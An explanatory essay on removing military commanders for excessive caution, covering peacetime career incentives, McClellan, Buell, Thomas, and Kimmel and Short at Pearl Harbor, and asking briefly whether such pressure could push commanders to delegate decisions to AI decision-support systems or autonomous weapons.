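# Removing Wartime Commanders for Caution, and Whether It Would Favor Delegating Decisions to AI

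## What does it mean to relieve a commander, and why do careers reward caution in peacetime?

Relief of command is the removal of a military officer from a command before the posting would normally end. Superiors have relieved officers for everything from drunkenness to defeat, and it need not end an officer's career. Removals for excessive caution have become the basis of a general idea that officers in peacetime suffer more from a visible mistake than from a missed chance, while in a major war the reverse is true, and slow or passive commanders lose their posts to bolder ones. The standard American example is George McClellan, whom Abraham Lincoln removed from the Union's main eastern army in 1862, supposedly because McClellan would not fight. The idea now also applies to artificial intelligence, because software can find targets and propose actions faster than a human staff can, which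 gives a commander who is afraid of looking slow a reason to rely on it.

### Relief and its alternatives

Relief for cause means that a superior removes an officer because of performance or conduct, rather than as part of routine rotation. Under the U.S. Army's *AR 600-20 Army Command Policy* (2026), a higher-ranking commander who loses confidence in a subordinate commander may relieve that officer for misconduct, poor judgment, inability to complete assigned duties or similar reasons. Formal counseling normally comes first. Any commander may temporarily suspend a subordinate, but final relief requires written approval from the first general in the subordinate's chain of command. Until that approval arrives, the Army treats the removal as a suspension. A general who relieves a subordinate needs no further approval. The president is the only civilian who may exercise command, and presidents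 ordered some of the most famous removals, including McClellan's.

The U.S. Navy's *Officer Detachment for Cause* (2007) defines "detachment for cause" as administrative removal before the planned rotation date. For most officers, the Navy requires misconduct, gross negligence or poor performance that continued after attempts to correct it. For an officer in command, a superior's loss of confidence is enough, provided the superior can back it with facts and an admiral in the chain of command agrees. A superior who needs to get a mission done may also relieve a captain first and submit the formal request afterwards.

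Four other things can happen to an officer in trouble, and accounts of famous removals often run them together with relief:

- A court-martial is a criminal trial, with charges, a verdict and possibly a sentence. Relief needs none of these, and the Navy tells its commanders not to use detachment in place of discipline.
- A reprimand is a formal rebuke that can leave the officer in the job. The U.S. Army counts administrative reprimands as corrective measures, which do not constitute punishment.
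- Reassignment moves an officer to another post and need not imply any judgment, although a superior can use a quiet transfer to spare everyone a formal relief.
- Retirement ends active service altogether. It often follows a relief, but George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff in the Second World War, also retired older generals simply to make room for younger ones.

The meaning of "relief" differs between countries. In the Government of Canada's *Case 2024-207*, a review committee found that the Canadian rule on "relief from the performance of military duty" did not apply to an officer whose superior had ended his assignment two weeks early and given him other work. In American usage, removing an officer early from a command in this way could well count as relief.

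### The peacetime incentive

Few peacetime commanders lose their posts, and most of those who do have not made a military mistake. The Naval Inspector General's *Commanding Officer Detach for Cause Study* (2010) counted 80 US Navy commanding officers relieved between January 2005 and September 2010, or about one percent of the Navy's roughly 1,500 commanding officers each year. The United States was at war in Iraq and Afghanistan in those years, but its captains had no enemy fleet to fight. Personal misconduct accounted for 43 of the 80 cases, and about half of those 43 involved adultery, harassment, other sexual misconduct or inappropriate relationships. About two officers a year lost their commands over collisions, groundings and failed inspections, and slightly more over poor performance by the ship or unit. The study has no category for caution or missed opportunities. Some very passive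 captains may have been counted under "command performance", but nothing suggests that many were.

If peacetime pushes officers toward caution, it probably does so mainly through promotion, with relief as the extreme case. The mechanism has three steps.

The first is visibility. When an officer tries something difficult and fails, a damaged ship or an injured soldier leads to an investigation. Superiors who had relieved captains after accidents told the Naval Inspector General's team that the accident itself did not necessarily decide the matter. They said they acted because the investigation found serious lapses in procedure or a captain who had tolerated low standards for some time. Some ships that had no accidents presumably had similar lapses, but investigators had less reason to look for them.

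Under the U.S. Army's *AR 623-3* (2025), evaluation reports go to the boards that select officers for advancement. Each report covers only what happened within its own dates. Raters may enter any verified derogatory information, and they file an addendum if verification comes late. These rules make it easier to record a collision, which happens on a known day in front of witnesses, than a missed opportunity, because nobody can verify that an attack would have worked if nobody launched it. The regulation's list of factors for senior raters to weigh includes the risk involved and the "prudence and results of action taken". On paper, this protects an officer whose sensible gamble failed, but the list has no matching item for action not taken.

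Finally, a promotion board compares officers whose files mostly look excellent. The Naval Inspector General's team reviewed the service records of commanders relieved from 2008 to mid-2010, looking for early signs of trouble, and found no documented misconduct or substandard performance in any of them. If even these officers had clean files, their competitors presumably did too, so a single bad page makes it easy for a board to set one candidate apart from the rest. The U.S. Navy warns that a detachment for cause seriously affects promotion and future assignments. A milder bad report probably does some of the same damage, though this is harder to show.

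Suppose, for illustration, that a bold success in an exercise adds 1 point to an officer's career, a visible failure subtracts 10, and playing safe changes nothing. If *p* is the chance of success, boldness helps the officer's career on average only when *p* is greater than 10 × (1 − *p*), or above about 91 percent. An army that gained as much from a success as it lost from a failure would want the officer to try whenever the chance was above 50 percent. An officer protecting a career would therefore pass up every opportunity between those two figures, and evaluation reports would not record the missed opportunities.

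The strength of this incentive in practice is less certain. *How Are the Mighty Fallen*, a 2010 opinion essay by retired captain Kevin Eyer, described a "zero-defects mentality" that had taken hold in the Navy in the 1990s, and claimed that captains ran no risk of losing command for incompetence at warfighting. Eyer had commanded three cruisers, but his main quarrel was with the Navy's handling of mixed-gender crews, and some of his examples count against a zero-defects mentality: two captains who collided with dhows in the Persian Gulf kept their superiors' confidence, and only one captain in five years lost command over a failed material inspection. His best observation is that an admiral who dismisses a complaint against a captain without a full inquiry takes a personal risk, so few admirals do it, and their caution spreads downward. Pete Hegseth, as head of the Pentagon, also attacked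 risk aversion in 2025. There is still no good measure of the problem, partly because it would require counting missed opportunities, which leave no record.

### What war changes

War changes the calculation by adding a penalty for waiting. Suppose that an officer who lets the chance go now loses 5 points, because the enemy uses the time and a superior notices, while a failed attack still loses 10. Attacking is then the better choice whenever *p* − 10 × (1 − *p*) is greater than −5, which means a chance of success above 5/11, or about 45 percent. The penalty for waiting is enough to halve the threshold.

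In war, superiors also learn things about their officers that peacetime hides. Carlson (2020), in *'The Marshall System' in World War II, Myth and Reality*, a doctoral dissertation on American generals who failed, notes that the qualities Marshall wanted, "leadership, force, and vigor", are hard to see before a war. The Army looked for them in 1941 in maneuvers involving about half a million soldiers, but combat reveals them faster and more harshly. In September 1943 Dwight Eisenhower, then the Allied commander in the Mediterranean, wrote to Marshall about a corps commander he had decided to remove shortly after the landings at Salerno in Italy. Eisenhower did not fault the man's character or knowledge, but found him nervous and indecisive in battle, and wrote that "battle leadership is the test for which we have trained professional officers".

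Replacements also improve as a war goes on. On the first day, a general who removes one untested colonel can usually only appoint another. Some months later, he can choose from officers who have fought and done well. Marshall wrote in November 1942 that he meant to fill generals' posts in new units, as far as possible, with men with combat experience. He did not treat this as an absolute rule, since neither Eisenhower nor Omar Bradley had seen combat in the First World War. But the supply of tested officers made it possible to replace generals quickly, a practice the journalist Thomas Ricks later named the Marshall system.

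Eisenhower warned in his memoirs, which Carlson quotes, that relieving a combat commander "is something that is not to be done lightly in war". The troops may take it as a sign that headquarters is unhappy with them, and the superior has to judge whether the next officer will do better.

### Four kinds of reason

Whether war punishes caution depends on why commanders lost their posts, and there are four kinds of reasons. An invented officer, Colonel Pettit, can illustrate all four. The colonel commands a brigade on the south bank of a river, and the enemy is on the north bank.

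- *Error of action* is harm from something the commander did. Pettit sends two battalions across at night without scouting the far bank, and they walk into a minefield.
- *Failure to act* is harm, or a lost advantage, from something the commander did not do or did too late. A bridge stands almost unguarded for a day and a half while Pettit waits for more artillery ammunition. The enemy then brings up tanks and the chance is gone.
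- *Unreadiness* is failure to prepare for an enemy attack. The enemy crosses first, at dawn, and finds Pettit's vehicles parked in rows and half her guns without crews.
- *Other reasons* include health, politics and personal conflict, as well as the private misconduct that fills the peacetime lists. Pettit catches pneumonia, or she quarrels with the division commander, or a new minister wants the brigade for an ally.

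A commander's removal is good evidence that war punishes caution only if the commander was removed for failing to act. Being unready is easy to confuse with failing to act, since both are omissions, but an unready commander may be very bold. Pettit's guns, for example, could have lacked crews at dawn because she had spent the night preparing an attack.

Real cases are less clear-cut than Pettit's. A late and clumsy attack, for example, is both a failure to act and an error of action. Official explanations often do not help much, because "loss of confidence", which Eyer called a catch-all, would fit any of the four headings. Classifying a removal usually requires looking at what superiors wrote to each other beforehand and what they had been asking the commander to do.

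### The problem of hindsight

Hindsight also distorts judgments about failure to act more than judgments about the other grounds for relief. People call caution excessive once they know that the opportunity was real, which the commander did not know at the time.

Pettit's scouts report that the bridge is unguarded, but they have been wrong before, and based on their record there is a three-in-ten chance that the way is clear. If ten colonels each had this same evidence and decided to wait, on average three would later learn that they could have crossed unopposed, and a superior might well remove those three for timidity. The other seven, who were just as cautious, would look prudent or go unnoticed.

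Waiting may still have been the wrong choice. If the bridge was valuable enough, three chances in ten would justify the attempt, and all ten colonels deserve the criticism. The outcome cannot settle whether it was. Better evidence comes from before the outcome: the commander's orders and intelligence reports, and whether other officers with similar information moved. A superior who demanded an advance for weeks while the commander found reasons to stay put has a much stronger case than one who discovered the missed chance in captured documents, because the first superior's case does not rest on hindsight.

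Hindsight also flatters the bold. A commander who attacks against poor odds and wins rarely has to explain the odds.

### Software in the chain of decision

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends options while a person formally decides. It might pick out vehicles in drone video and list which to strike first. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without another human decision after someone launches it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes weapons that can loiter over an area, search for targets by themselves and destroy themselves in the strike.

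People often propose a "human in the loop" as the safeguard, meaning that a person must take part in the decision before the system's output becomes an action. Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the phrase gives a false sense of security because of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. More human control is also not always safer. The Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, since manual corrections make a crash more likely. US policy accordingly calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not require a person to control every step.

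Delegation to AI therefore covers any arrangement in which a system chooses or carries out actions without a person's considered decision on each one. This includes the use of autonomous weapons, but an officer who approves every recommendation on a screen within seconds has also delegated, whatever the formal procedure.

If commanders fear being removed because an enemy or a fellow commander decides and moves faster, would they hand their decisions to AI systems? And would the commanders who were removed for being slow have kept their posts if they had decided faster?

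## Was McClellan removed for excessive caution?

George McClellan was removed mostly for excessive caution. On 29 November 1862, about three weeks after removing him from command of the Army of the Potomac, Abraham Lincoln discussed the matter with Orville Browning, a senator from Illinois and an old friend. Browning wrote in his diary that Lincoln ended, as he always did on this subject, by saying that McClellan's great defect was "his excess of caution". Lincoln thought no Union general was better at preparing an army or handling it in the field, and that nobody could have fought the battle of Antietam more ably. But he complained that McClellan moved too slowly before the battle and would not pursue the enemy after it.

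Lincoln had other motives too. McClellan was a political opponent, some officers in his army talked of a compromise with the South, and Lincoln removed him the day after an election. These motives help to explain the timing and make the case less clear-cut than its reputation suggests, but McClellan's failure to act was still the main reason.

### From the Peninsula to Antietam

McClellan took over the army in July 1861, after the Union's defeat at Bull Run, and spent that autumn and winter training it. In the spring of 1862 he moved it by sea to the Peninsula, southeast of the Confederate capital at Richmond. In early April he had about 58,000 men there, facing about 11,000 Confederates behind a river and a swamp at Yorktown. Lincoln told him to break the line at once. McClellan feared a slaughter and began a siege that lasted a month, and within two weeks another 40,000 Confederates had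 arrived. *In Defense of McClellan* (Gene Thorp, 2012) gives these figures and argues that he was right to hesitate, because the only ground open to attack was two miles wide and covered by heavy artillery from three sides. McClellan's army eventually got within six miles of Richmond. Robert E. Lee then attacked it in the Seven Days' Battles (25 June to 1 July) and drove it back to the James River.

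McClellan greatly overestimated the enemy's numbers throughout. Near Richmond he put Lee's strength at 200,000. *Pinkerton and Mac*, an online discussion of the campaign, quotes the historian Joseph Harsh's count of about 112,200, and many other historians say about 90,000. McClellan had roughly 95,000 to 106,000 men, so Lee may have had slightly more, but not nearly twice as many.

On the eve of Antietam, McClellan reported 120,000 Confederates, at least a quarter more men than he had. Stephen Sears, in *McClellan at Antietam*, considers this about three times the real number. Thorp argues that Lee began the campaign with at least 75,000, because Lee had 64,273 men present on 10 October and had reported 13,417 losses. Most historians reply that tens of thousands had straggled before the battle and rejoined afterwards. Thorp finds this hard to believe, since somebody would have had to feed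 and lead the stragglers. Even if Thorp is right, McClellan's estimate was 60 percent too high.

A general who thinks he is outnumbered has a reason to keep troops in reserve, so some of McClellan's apparent timidity came from bad information. But he was partly responsible for that information. According to Sears, McClellan was inflating enemy numbers before his intelligence chief, Allan Pinkerton, began contributing to the overestimates.

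In August the administration withdrew the army from the Peninsula and gave most of it to General John Pope. Lee soon defeated Pope at the Second Battle of Bull Run. Lincoln put McClellan in charge of Washington's defenses on 2 September, against the wishes of nearly all his cabinet. "We must use what tools we have," he told his secretary John Hay, who recorded the remark in his diary on 5 September. When Lee crossed into Maryland, Lincoln asked Ambrose Burnside, one of McClellan's corps commanders and a close friend, to lead the army against him. Burnside thought the responsibility was too great and declined, so McClellan led it instead.

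On 13 September Union soldiers found a copy of Lee's orders, which showed that he had split his army into five parts. Sears argued in a 1983 book that McClellan had verified the orders before noon and then waited 18 hours to move, relying partly on a telegram to Lincoln apparently marked as sent at noon. The researcher Maurice D'Aoust later found the original receipt, which shows that McClellan sent the telegram at midnight. According to Thorp's reconstruction, the orders reached McClellan shortly before three in the afternoon, and his leading corps was on the road by half past three. If that is right, the most famous example of McClellan's slowness is largely the result of a mistake about when he sent a telegram.

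McClellan's conduct of the battle itself, on 17 September, is harder to defend. He sent in his corps one after another, which let Lee shift men to each threatened point, and he kept a large reserve out of the fighting. He did not attack the next day, and Lee recrossed the Potomac into Virginia. Joseph Hooker, who had commanded the first corps to attack, called McClellan "timid and hesitating when decision is necessary" in a conversation that Treasury Secretary Salmon Chase recorded in his diary. Hooker was a rival for McClellan's job, but Lincoln independently reached much the same view. He told Browning that McClellan had taken six days to march 40 miles before the battle, too slowly to save the Union garrison at Harpers Ferry, and had then let Lee's army escape when he should have destroyed it.

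### Lincoln's test

Lincoln visited the army in early October and, according to HistoryNet's account of the removal, told McClellan that he would be "a ruined man" if he did not move quickly. On 6 October the general-in-chief, Henry Halleck, passed on Lincoln's order to cross the Potomac and either fight the enemy or drive them south, but McClellan stayed where he was.

Lincoln opened his letter of 13 October to McClellan by reminding him of an earlier talk about his "over-cautiousness". Most of the letter is a military argument. McClellan had said he could not supply his army at Winchester, in northern Virginia, until workers repaired a railroad. Lincoln answered that Lee was already supplying an army there, almost twice as far from a working railroad and with no more than half as many wagons. Waiting for the repair, he wrote, would use up the rest of the autumn and ignore "the question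 of time, which can not, and must not be ignored".

Lincoln then argued that McClellan was nearer to Richmond than Lee was. Lee's road followed the arc of a circle while McClellan's followed the chord, and the roads were equally good. If McClellan took this shorter route, he could threaten Lee's supply line, and Lee would have to fight in the open or lose the race. Lincoln thought McClellan could fail to arrive first only if the enemy marched better. He nevertheless finished by writing that the letter was "in no sense an order".

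Lincoln told Hay in September 1864 that this race had decided the matter. He had begun to fear that McClellan "was playing false", saw that the general could intercept Lee on the way to Richmond, and "determined to make that the test", as HistoryNet quotes him. If McClellan let Lee get away, Lincoln would remove him. By the time he told Hay this, McClellan was running against him for president, so Lincoln had some incentive, and had had two years, to improve the story. The letter makes his account more credible because it shows that he had described the race and his expectations before anyone knew the result.

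McClellan blamed supply shortages, telling Washington that his men lacked shoes and clothing and that he was getting only 150 horses a week. Halleck replied on 14 October that the quartermaster-general, Montgomery Meigs, had filled every requisition for shoes and clothing. Meigs blamed the railroads for late deliveries, and mentioned 51 boxes of clothing lost to Confederate cavalry at Chambersburg. The historian George Rable, in *Little Mac's Big Fall*, concludes that the supply problems were real and that many people shared the blame. Meigs had trouble finding the 13,000 more horses McClellan wanted, and some goods were held up after they reached the army. But McClellan's own chief quartermaster admitted that an army will never move if it waits until every commander has all he wants.

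Lincoln's comparison with Lee was somewhat unfair, since Lee had fewer men and animals to feed and was in friendly country. But the objection was still reasonable, because McClellan treated every shortage as a reason to stay put. Faster decisions alone, however, could have eliminated only part of the delay. By late October Lincoln had lost patience. When he read a dispatch about sore-tongued and tired horses, he asked McClellan what the horses had done since Antietam to tire them.

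The army began to cross the Potomac on 26 October. Lincoln seemed satisfied at first, and on the 29th he telegraphed McClellan that he was "much pleased with the movement of the army". But McClellan took six days to cross a river that Lee's army had crossed in one night, and another six to march 40 miles south to the Warrenton area. The historian James McPherson, quoted by Susan Segal (2013), calculated that one of Lee's two corps marched almost twice as far in those twelve days and placed itself in McClellan's way.

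Lincoln signed the order relieving McClellan and appointing Burnside on 5 November. The text in the army's official records includes no explanation. On the night of the 7th, Brigadier General Catharinus Buckingham took the order first to Burnside, who objected until Buckingham told him that the command would otherwise go to Hooker, whom Burnside disliked. The two then delivered it to McClellan.

### Insubordination and party politics

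McClellan gave Lincoln many grounds for dismissal besides slowness. William Drake, a US Air Force colonel, recounts in *The Dismissal of General McClellan* (1994) that McClellan came home one evening in 1861, learned that the president was waiting in the parlor, and went up to bed. In June 1862 McClellan sent a telegram accusing Edwin Stanton, the secretary of war, of doing his best to sacrifice the army, but a telegraph operator deleted the sentence before Stanton could see it. Lincoln put up with rudeness like this for over a year. The more serious charge is that McClellan disobeyed the order of 6 October for nearly three weeks. Since the order was to advance, this is really the charge of inaction in another form.

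Lincoln's fear that McClellan was "playing false" is a bigger problem for the standard account, because it was a suspicion of disloyalty rather than caution. In late September Hay wrote that Lincoln had heard of an officer who said the army did not intend to gain a decisive victory. Lincoln investigated and dismissed the officer, Major John Key, within days. He also seems to have believed for a while that McClellan had wanted Pope to lose. But by late November he told Browning that he knew of no reason to suspect anyone of bad faith in Pope's defeat except Fitz John Porter, a friend of McClellan's whom Lincoln had relieved in the same order as McClellan. Lincoln may have been protecting McClellan, but he had little reason to after removing him. Most likely Lincoln was never sure why McClellan held back, and decided that the reason no longer mattered.

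The evidence for a political explanation is that McClellan was a Democrat who opposed emancipation, and that many of his soldiers thought Republican radicals had forced him out. Chase and Stanton certainly wanted him gone. But the radicals gained little from his successor, Burnside, who was McClellan's friend. Lincoln had first offered Burnside the army in late July, well before the autumn campaign for Congress. On 6 November Francis Preston Blair, an old ally of Lincoln's, went to the White House to plead for McClellan, arguing that a victory under him would divide the Democrats. Lincoln answered that he had tried long enough "to bore with an auger too dull to take hold", and that McClellan had "the slows".

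The elections had more to do with the date of McClellan's removal than with the decision to remove him. According to Drake, Lincoln told his vice president on 13 October that he would already have dismissed McClellan if not for the midterms. Lincoln wrote his long letter about the race to Richmond the same day, so that test may have been partly a formality. His friendly telegram of 29 October suggests that McClellan could still have kept his command by winning the race, though the evidence is thin either way. Republicans lost heavily on 4 November, especially in New York, and Lincoln signed the removal order the next day.

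Politics and caution are also hard to separate as reasons for McClellan's removal because the army's inactivity was a political problem. Newspaper editors warned Lincoln in October that it would cost Republicans votes, and the financier Jay Cooke wrote that it was reducing sales of government bonds. McClellan, a Democrat, would have been much harder to remove if he had chased Lee into Virginia in September.

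### Why it took fifteen months

For most of that time Lincoln had nobody better. Burnside refused the command in July and again in September, and Pope had failed. McClellan was also the obvious man to rebuild a beaten army, which was Lincoln's greatest need in the first week of September.

Lincoln also worried about the soldiers' loyalty. Looking over the camps at Antietam, he told a friend that this was "General McClellan's bodyguard", not the Army of the Potomac. When the army learned of McClellan's removal, officers threatened to resign, and some men offered to march on Washington if he gave the word. Rable found much talk like this but no real trouble, though Lincoln could not have known in advance that none would follow.

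Drake mostly blames Lincoln's character, which he considers too tolerant, and thinks the delay in removing McClellan probably led to thousands of deaths. Lincoln's habit of sending a general long letters that were not orders supports the first point. The claim about deaths is much less certain, because it assumes that some available general would have done better, and the army's next two commanders both lost badly. Segal, following the historian Matthew Pinsker, concludes that Lincoln acted fairly quickly.

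### The case for McClellan

McClellan's defenders point out that between 6 and 19 September he marched 70 miles with an army he had only just reassembled, fought two battles on the attack against an enemy he believed to be stronger, and drove Lee out of Maryland, as Lincoln had asked. Thorp adds that about a fifth of McClellan's men at Antietam were raw recruits, some of whom learned to fire a musket on the way. Lincoln also held back 33,000 men McClellan had expected for the Peninsula campaign. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *George B. McClellan*, the historian Ethan Rafuse considers the general's preference for sieges and careful maneuver reasonable. McClellan wanted the South back in the Union and thought that bloody battles would make this harder.

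Ulysses Grant, who later commanded all the Union armies, also sympathized with McClellan. He thought McClellan had received enormous responsibility too early, with a new army and an impatient Congress, and might have done as well as anyone if he had worked his way up. A relative of Lee's reported that Lee considered McClellan the best Union general he had faced, but this is secondhand, and generals often praise opponents they have beaten.

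The usual story may also be unreliable, because McClellan's enemies helped write it. Hay and his fellow secretary John Nicolay wrote a ten-volume biography of Lincoln, and Rable's *Lincoln and McClellan* quotes Hay advising Nicolay that they must seem fair to McClellan "while we are destroying him".

The defense is persuasive about the Peninsula, where Lincoln made mistakes of his own, and about the march to Antietam. It is much weaker on the five weeks after the battle, when McClellan had a direct order, good roads and a beaten enemy a short distance away. The evidence that Lincoln wanted him to move comes from letters written at the time.

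### What happened to Burnside

McClellan is supposed to have told Lincoln that he might find generals who would go faster, but few who would go further. *Lincoln Fires McClellan*, from the Library of Congress, repeats the remark, and Burnside's campaign soon gave it some support. Burnside marched the army quickly to the Rappahannock River opposite Fredericksburg, but then had to wait for pontoon bridges. By the time they arrived, Lee's army was gathering on the heights across the river. Lincoln was willing to consider a further delay. He told Browning in late November that crossing in the face of an enemy was very hazardous, and that he, Halleck and Burnside were debating whether to wait a few days for a diversion.

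On 13 December Burnside repeatedly sent his men uphill against entrenched infantry and artillery. The Union had about 12,600 men killed, wounded, captured or missing, while the Confederates had roughly 5,000. Burnside tried another advance in January, but mud stopped it, and Lincoln replaced him with Hooker later that month.

Burnside lost his command after eleven weeks and Pope lost his after about ten, both following failed offensives, while McClellan kept his for fifteen months. The comparison is a little unfair to Lincoln, because McClellan spent much of the first year building the army. Still, a Union general in 1862 who wanted to keep his job would not have concluded that attacking was safe, since defeat in an attack ended a command faster than delay did.

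### Buell and Thomas

Don Carlos Buell is the closest parallel to McClellan. He commanded the Union army in Kentucky and Tennessee, and spent the summer of 1862 advancing slowly on Chattanooga and repairing railroads. A Confederate army then got around him into Kentucky. Buell fought it at Perryville on 8 October and it retreated, but he did not pursue it into East Tennessee as Lincoln wished. Halleck wrote to him that the president could not understand why Union troops did not march, live and fight as the enemy did, almost the same argument Lincoln had just made to McClellan. Buell lost his command on 24 October, and Stanton thought McClellan should be removed too. Politics complicates this case as well, since Buell was another conservative and midwestern governors had been demanding his removal, but he clearly belongs among the generals whom Lincoln removed for failing to act.

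His successor, William Rosecrans, won a battle with heavy losses at the turn of the year, then did not advance for almost six months while Washington complained. His recent victory evidently helped him keep his command until he lost the battle of Chickamauga the following September.

George Thomas came within days of losing his command for a delay that turned out well. In early December 1864 a Confederate army under John Bell Hood camped outside Nashville. It was much smaller than the force Thomas had gathered. Grant, in Virginia, feared that Hood would slip past and march north, and told Thomas to attack at once. Thomas wanted to find horses for his cavalry first. On 9 December Grant asked for an order replacing him, then suspended it when Thomas reported that freezing rain had covered the ground with ice. On the 13th Grant sent General John Logan toward Nashville with authority to take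 over if Thomas had still not moved, and then set out himself.

The ice melted on the 14th, and Thomas attacked the next morning. In two days he broke Hood's army and captured about 4,500 of its soldiers, losing about 3,000 of his own men. The cavalry he had waited for helped turn the Confederate flank and chase the survivors. The victory shows that Grant was about to remove a general who was right about his own army, though it does not prove that every day of waiting was necessary. Hood was weak from the start, and an earlier attack might also have worked. Grant conceded in his report the next year that people would accept the result as a vindication of Thomas's judgment.

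Thomas and McClellan both had larger armies than their opponents, and both told impatient superiors that they needed horses. But Thomas named what he was waiting for and attacked as soon as he had it and the ground allowed, whereas McClellan's list of needs kept growing. A superior can see this difference only by waiting to see what the general does, and Grant nearly did not wait long enough. If the ice had lasted a few more days, Logan would probably have arrived and led the attack, and Thomas might now be remembered as another overcautious general.

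## Were Kimmel and Short removed for caution or for being unprepared?

Admiral Husband Kimmel and Lieutenant General Walter Short lost their commands because they were unprepared for an attack. Kimmel led the US Pacific Fleet, and Short led the Army forces in Hawaii, whose main job was to protect that fleet in harbor. On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor, killing 2,403 Americans and sinking or damaging 21 ships. Both men lost their commands nine days later. Lincoln had pressed McClellan for weeks to pursue a beaten enemy, but nobody had asked Kimmel or Short to attack anyone, since the United States was still at peace. Kimmel's best-known omission, the lack of long-range air patrols, resulted partly from his preparations for an offensive.

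### The warnings of 27 November

Ten days before the attack, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, sent Kimmel a dispatch that he called "a war warning". Stark expected an aggressive move by Japan within days and ordered "an appropriate defensive deployment". He listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as likely targets. Three days earlier he had mentioned a possible surprise move "in any direction", but he left that phrase out of the war warning. Neither message named Hawaii. In 1944 a Navy court of inquiry made up of three admirals concluded that the war warning had directed attention away from Pearl Harbor (reprinted in Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack, 1946).

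Short's warning came the same day from the War Department, in George Marshall's name. It described hostile action as "possible at any moment" and told him to carry out reconnaissance and any other measures he thought necessary. But it also told him not to alarm civilians, and Washington wanted Japan to commit the first overt act. Richey (1988) writes in *Lieutenant General Walter C. Short* that several senior officials had changed the draft, and that the result was so ambiguous that people later called it the "Do or Don't" message.

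Short had three levels of alert and chose the lowest, which guarded only against sabotage. Ground crews parked the Army's planes unarmed in the open, wingtip to wingtip, which made them easy to guard but also easy to bomb. Short thought an air attack very unlikely and wanted to keep training bomber crews for the Philippines. He also believed that Washington was mainly afraid of an incident in Hawaii. That belief does look like peacetime caution, although his superiors had encouraged it. Richey replies that Short had sent his troops to their battle stations for exercises several times that year, so one more alert would probably not have alarmed anyone.

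Short reported to Washington that he had alerted his command against sabotage, and nobody objected. Marshall later told Congress, "That was my opportunity to intervene and I did not do it."

The two commanders were on friendly terms but did not ask each other enough questions. Short assumed the Navy was flying long-range patrols. Kimmel learned on 2 December that American intelligence had lost track of several Japanese carriers, but did not tell Short. The Army's radar stations normally ran from four to seven in the morning, the hours Short considered most dangerous. On 7 December two privates kept one station on past seven for extra training and saw a large group of aircraft more than 130 miles to the north. They telephoned an inexperienced lieutenant, who assumed the aircraft were American bombers due from California.

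### Was Kimmel saving his planes for an attack?

Kimmel limited searches by his patrol planes largely to save the planes for an offensive. The Navy's war plan required him to raid Japanese bases in the Marshall Islands within 13 days of the start of a war, and he would need the planes to scout for the raid. *Reopen the Kimmel Case* (Gannon, 1994) quotes his testimony that he had received orders "not once but twice" to be ready for it. Charles McMorris, his war plans officer, testified that constant searches would have left many planes needing engine overhauls just when the fleet needed them most.

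Gannon, who wrote in Kimmel's defense, calculates that searching all the way around Oahu required 84 planes for one day, or about 250 to sustain the search. The Navy had 49 patrol planes in flying condition there, with few spare parts and no spare crews. By these figures, Kimmel could have searched a little over half the area around Oahu for a few days, or about a fifth of it indefinitely. After discussing the matter with his staff, he ordered no routine long-range patrols.

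Kimmel wanted to save the patrol planes' engines for the offensive, but he also thought he could do without patrols. He and his advisers considered an attack on Hawaii a remote possibility, and McMorris saw no chance of a surprise air raid on Pearl Harbor. If they had expected one, they would presumably have accepted the wear on the engines.

Kimmel was certainly not timid about submarines, which he considered the more likely threat. He exceeded his instructions by ordering his ships to sink any unidentified submarine in Hawaiian waters, and he risked committing the overt act that Washington wanted to leave to Japan. An admiral who mainly wanted to avoid a visible mistake would hardly have issued that order. On the morning of 7 December, shortly before the air attack, a destroyer and a patrol plane carried it out and sank a midget submarine.

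Admiral Ernest King, the Navy's wartime chief, thought Kimmel should at least have patrolled the most dangerous sectors in the last few days before the attack. Kimmel's predecessor, James Richardson, had done this with his few planes. But Richardson gave priority to an arc running from the south through the west to just short of north, and the Japanese planes came from due north. Kimmel argued that an enemy would soon learn which sectors he was searching and approach through another. Chester Nimitz, who took over the fleet at the end of December, agreed.

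Edwin Dorn, an under secretary of defense, made a better objection in the Department of Defense's *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995). He pointed out that Kimmel did not have to choose between a perfect search and none, and suggested that destroyers and cruisers could have filled some of the gaps. The Navy court had rejected using ships because it would have scattered the fleet and exposed it to defeat piece by piece. A partial search might not have found the carriers, but even a few hours' notice would have let the Army arm its fighters and bring ammunition to its guns. Only four Army fighters got off the ground during the first wave.

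### Relief first, inquiries afterwards

Frank Knox, the secretary of the navy, visited Hawaii on 11 and 12 December. He reported to Franklin Roosevelt on the 14th that both commanders admitted they had not expected an air attack and had taken no adequate measures against one. On the 16th the Navy relieved Kimmel and the Army relieved Short. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, gave "the absence of preparedness" as the reason for Short's removal. He added that the men responsible for the base's future security should not be involved in an investigation at the same time.

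That investigation, led by the Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts, began on 18 December, two days after the removals. Kimmel and Short therefore lost their posts on the basis of one short visit. The Department of Defense review still considered the quick removals proper, since a loss of confidence was enough to justify them.

Both men went back to two-star rank and asked for new commands, but got none. Short retired on 28 February 1942 and Kimmel on 1 March. Richey writes that the Army forced Short out under threat of court-martial, whereas Dorn found no evidence that anyone forced either man to retire. In Dorn's account, Short submitted his retirement papers hoping that the Army would refuse them, and Kimmel took the news as a signal to do the same. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because having no job and facing a possible trial can push a general to retire without a direct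 order.

### What the inquiries found

In January 1942 the Roberts Commission, the harshest of the inquiries, found Kimmel and Short guilty of "dereliction of duty", a severe rebuke but not a court-martial offense at the time.

The Navy's court reached almost the opposite conclusion about Kimmel in October 1944. It found that no one in the Navy had committed an offense or deserved serious blame, and it considered Kimmel's decision about the patrols sound. But it criticized Stark for failing to pass on important information. American codebreakers had read messages in which Tokyo asked its agents exactly where ships lay in Pearl Harbor, and Kimmel never saw these messages. He later insisted that if he had, he would have set the war plan aside and sent out every plane.

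King reviewed the court's report the following month and disagreed with much of it. He thought the messages Kimmel did receive, including one about Japanese consulates destroying their codes, should have made him more careful as December began. But King judged Stark and Kimmel in the same terms, writing that their derelictions were "faults of omission rather than faults of commission" and showed a lack of the superior judgment their posts required. He saw no grounds for a trial. A retired admiral arguing Kimmel's side in a 1999 debate, published in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Pearl Harbor and the Kimmel Controversy* (2000), said that King took back his criticism in 1948.

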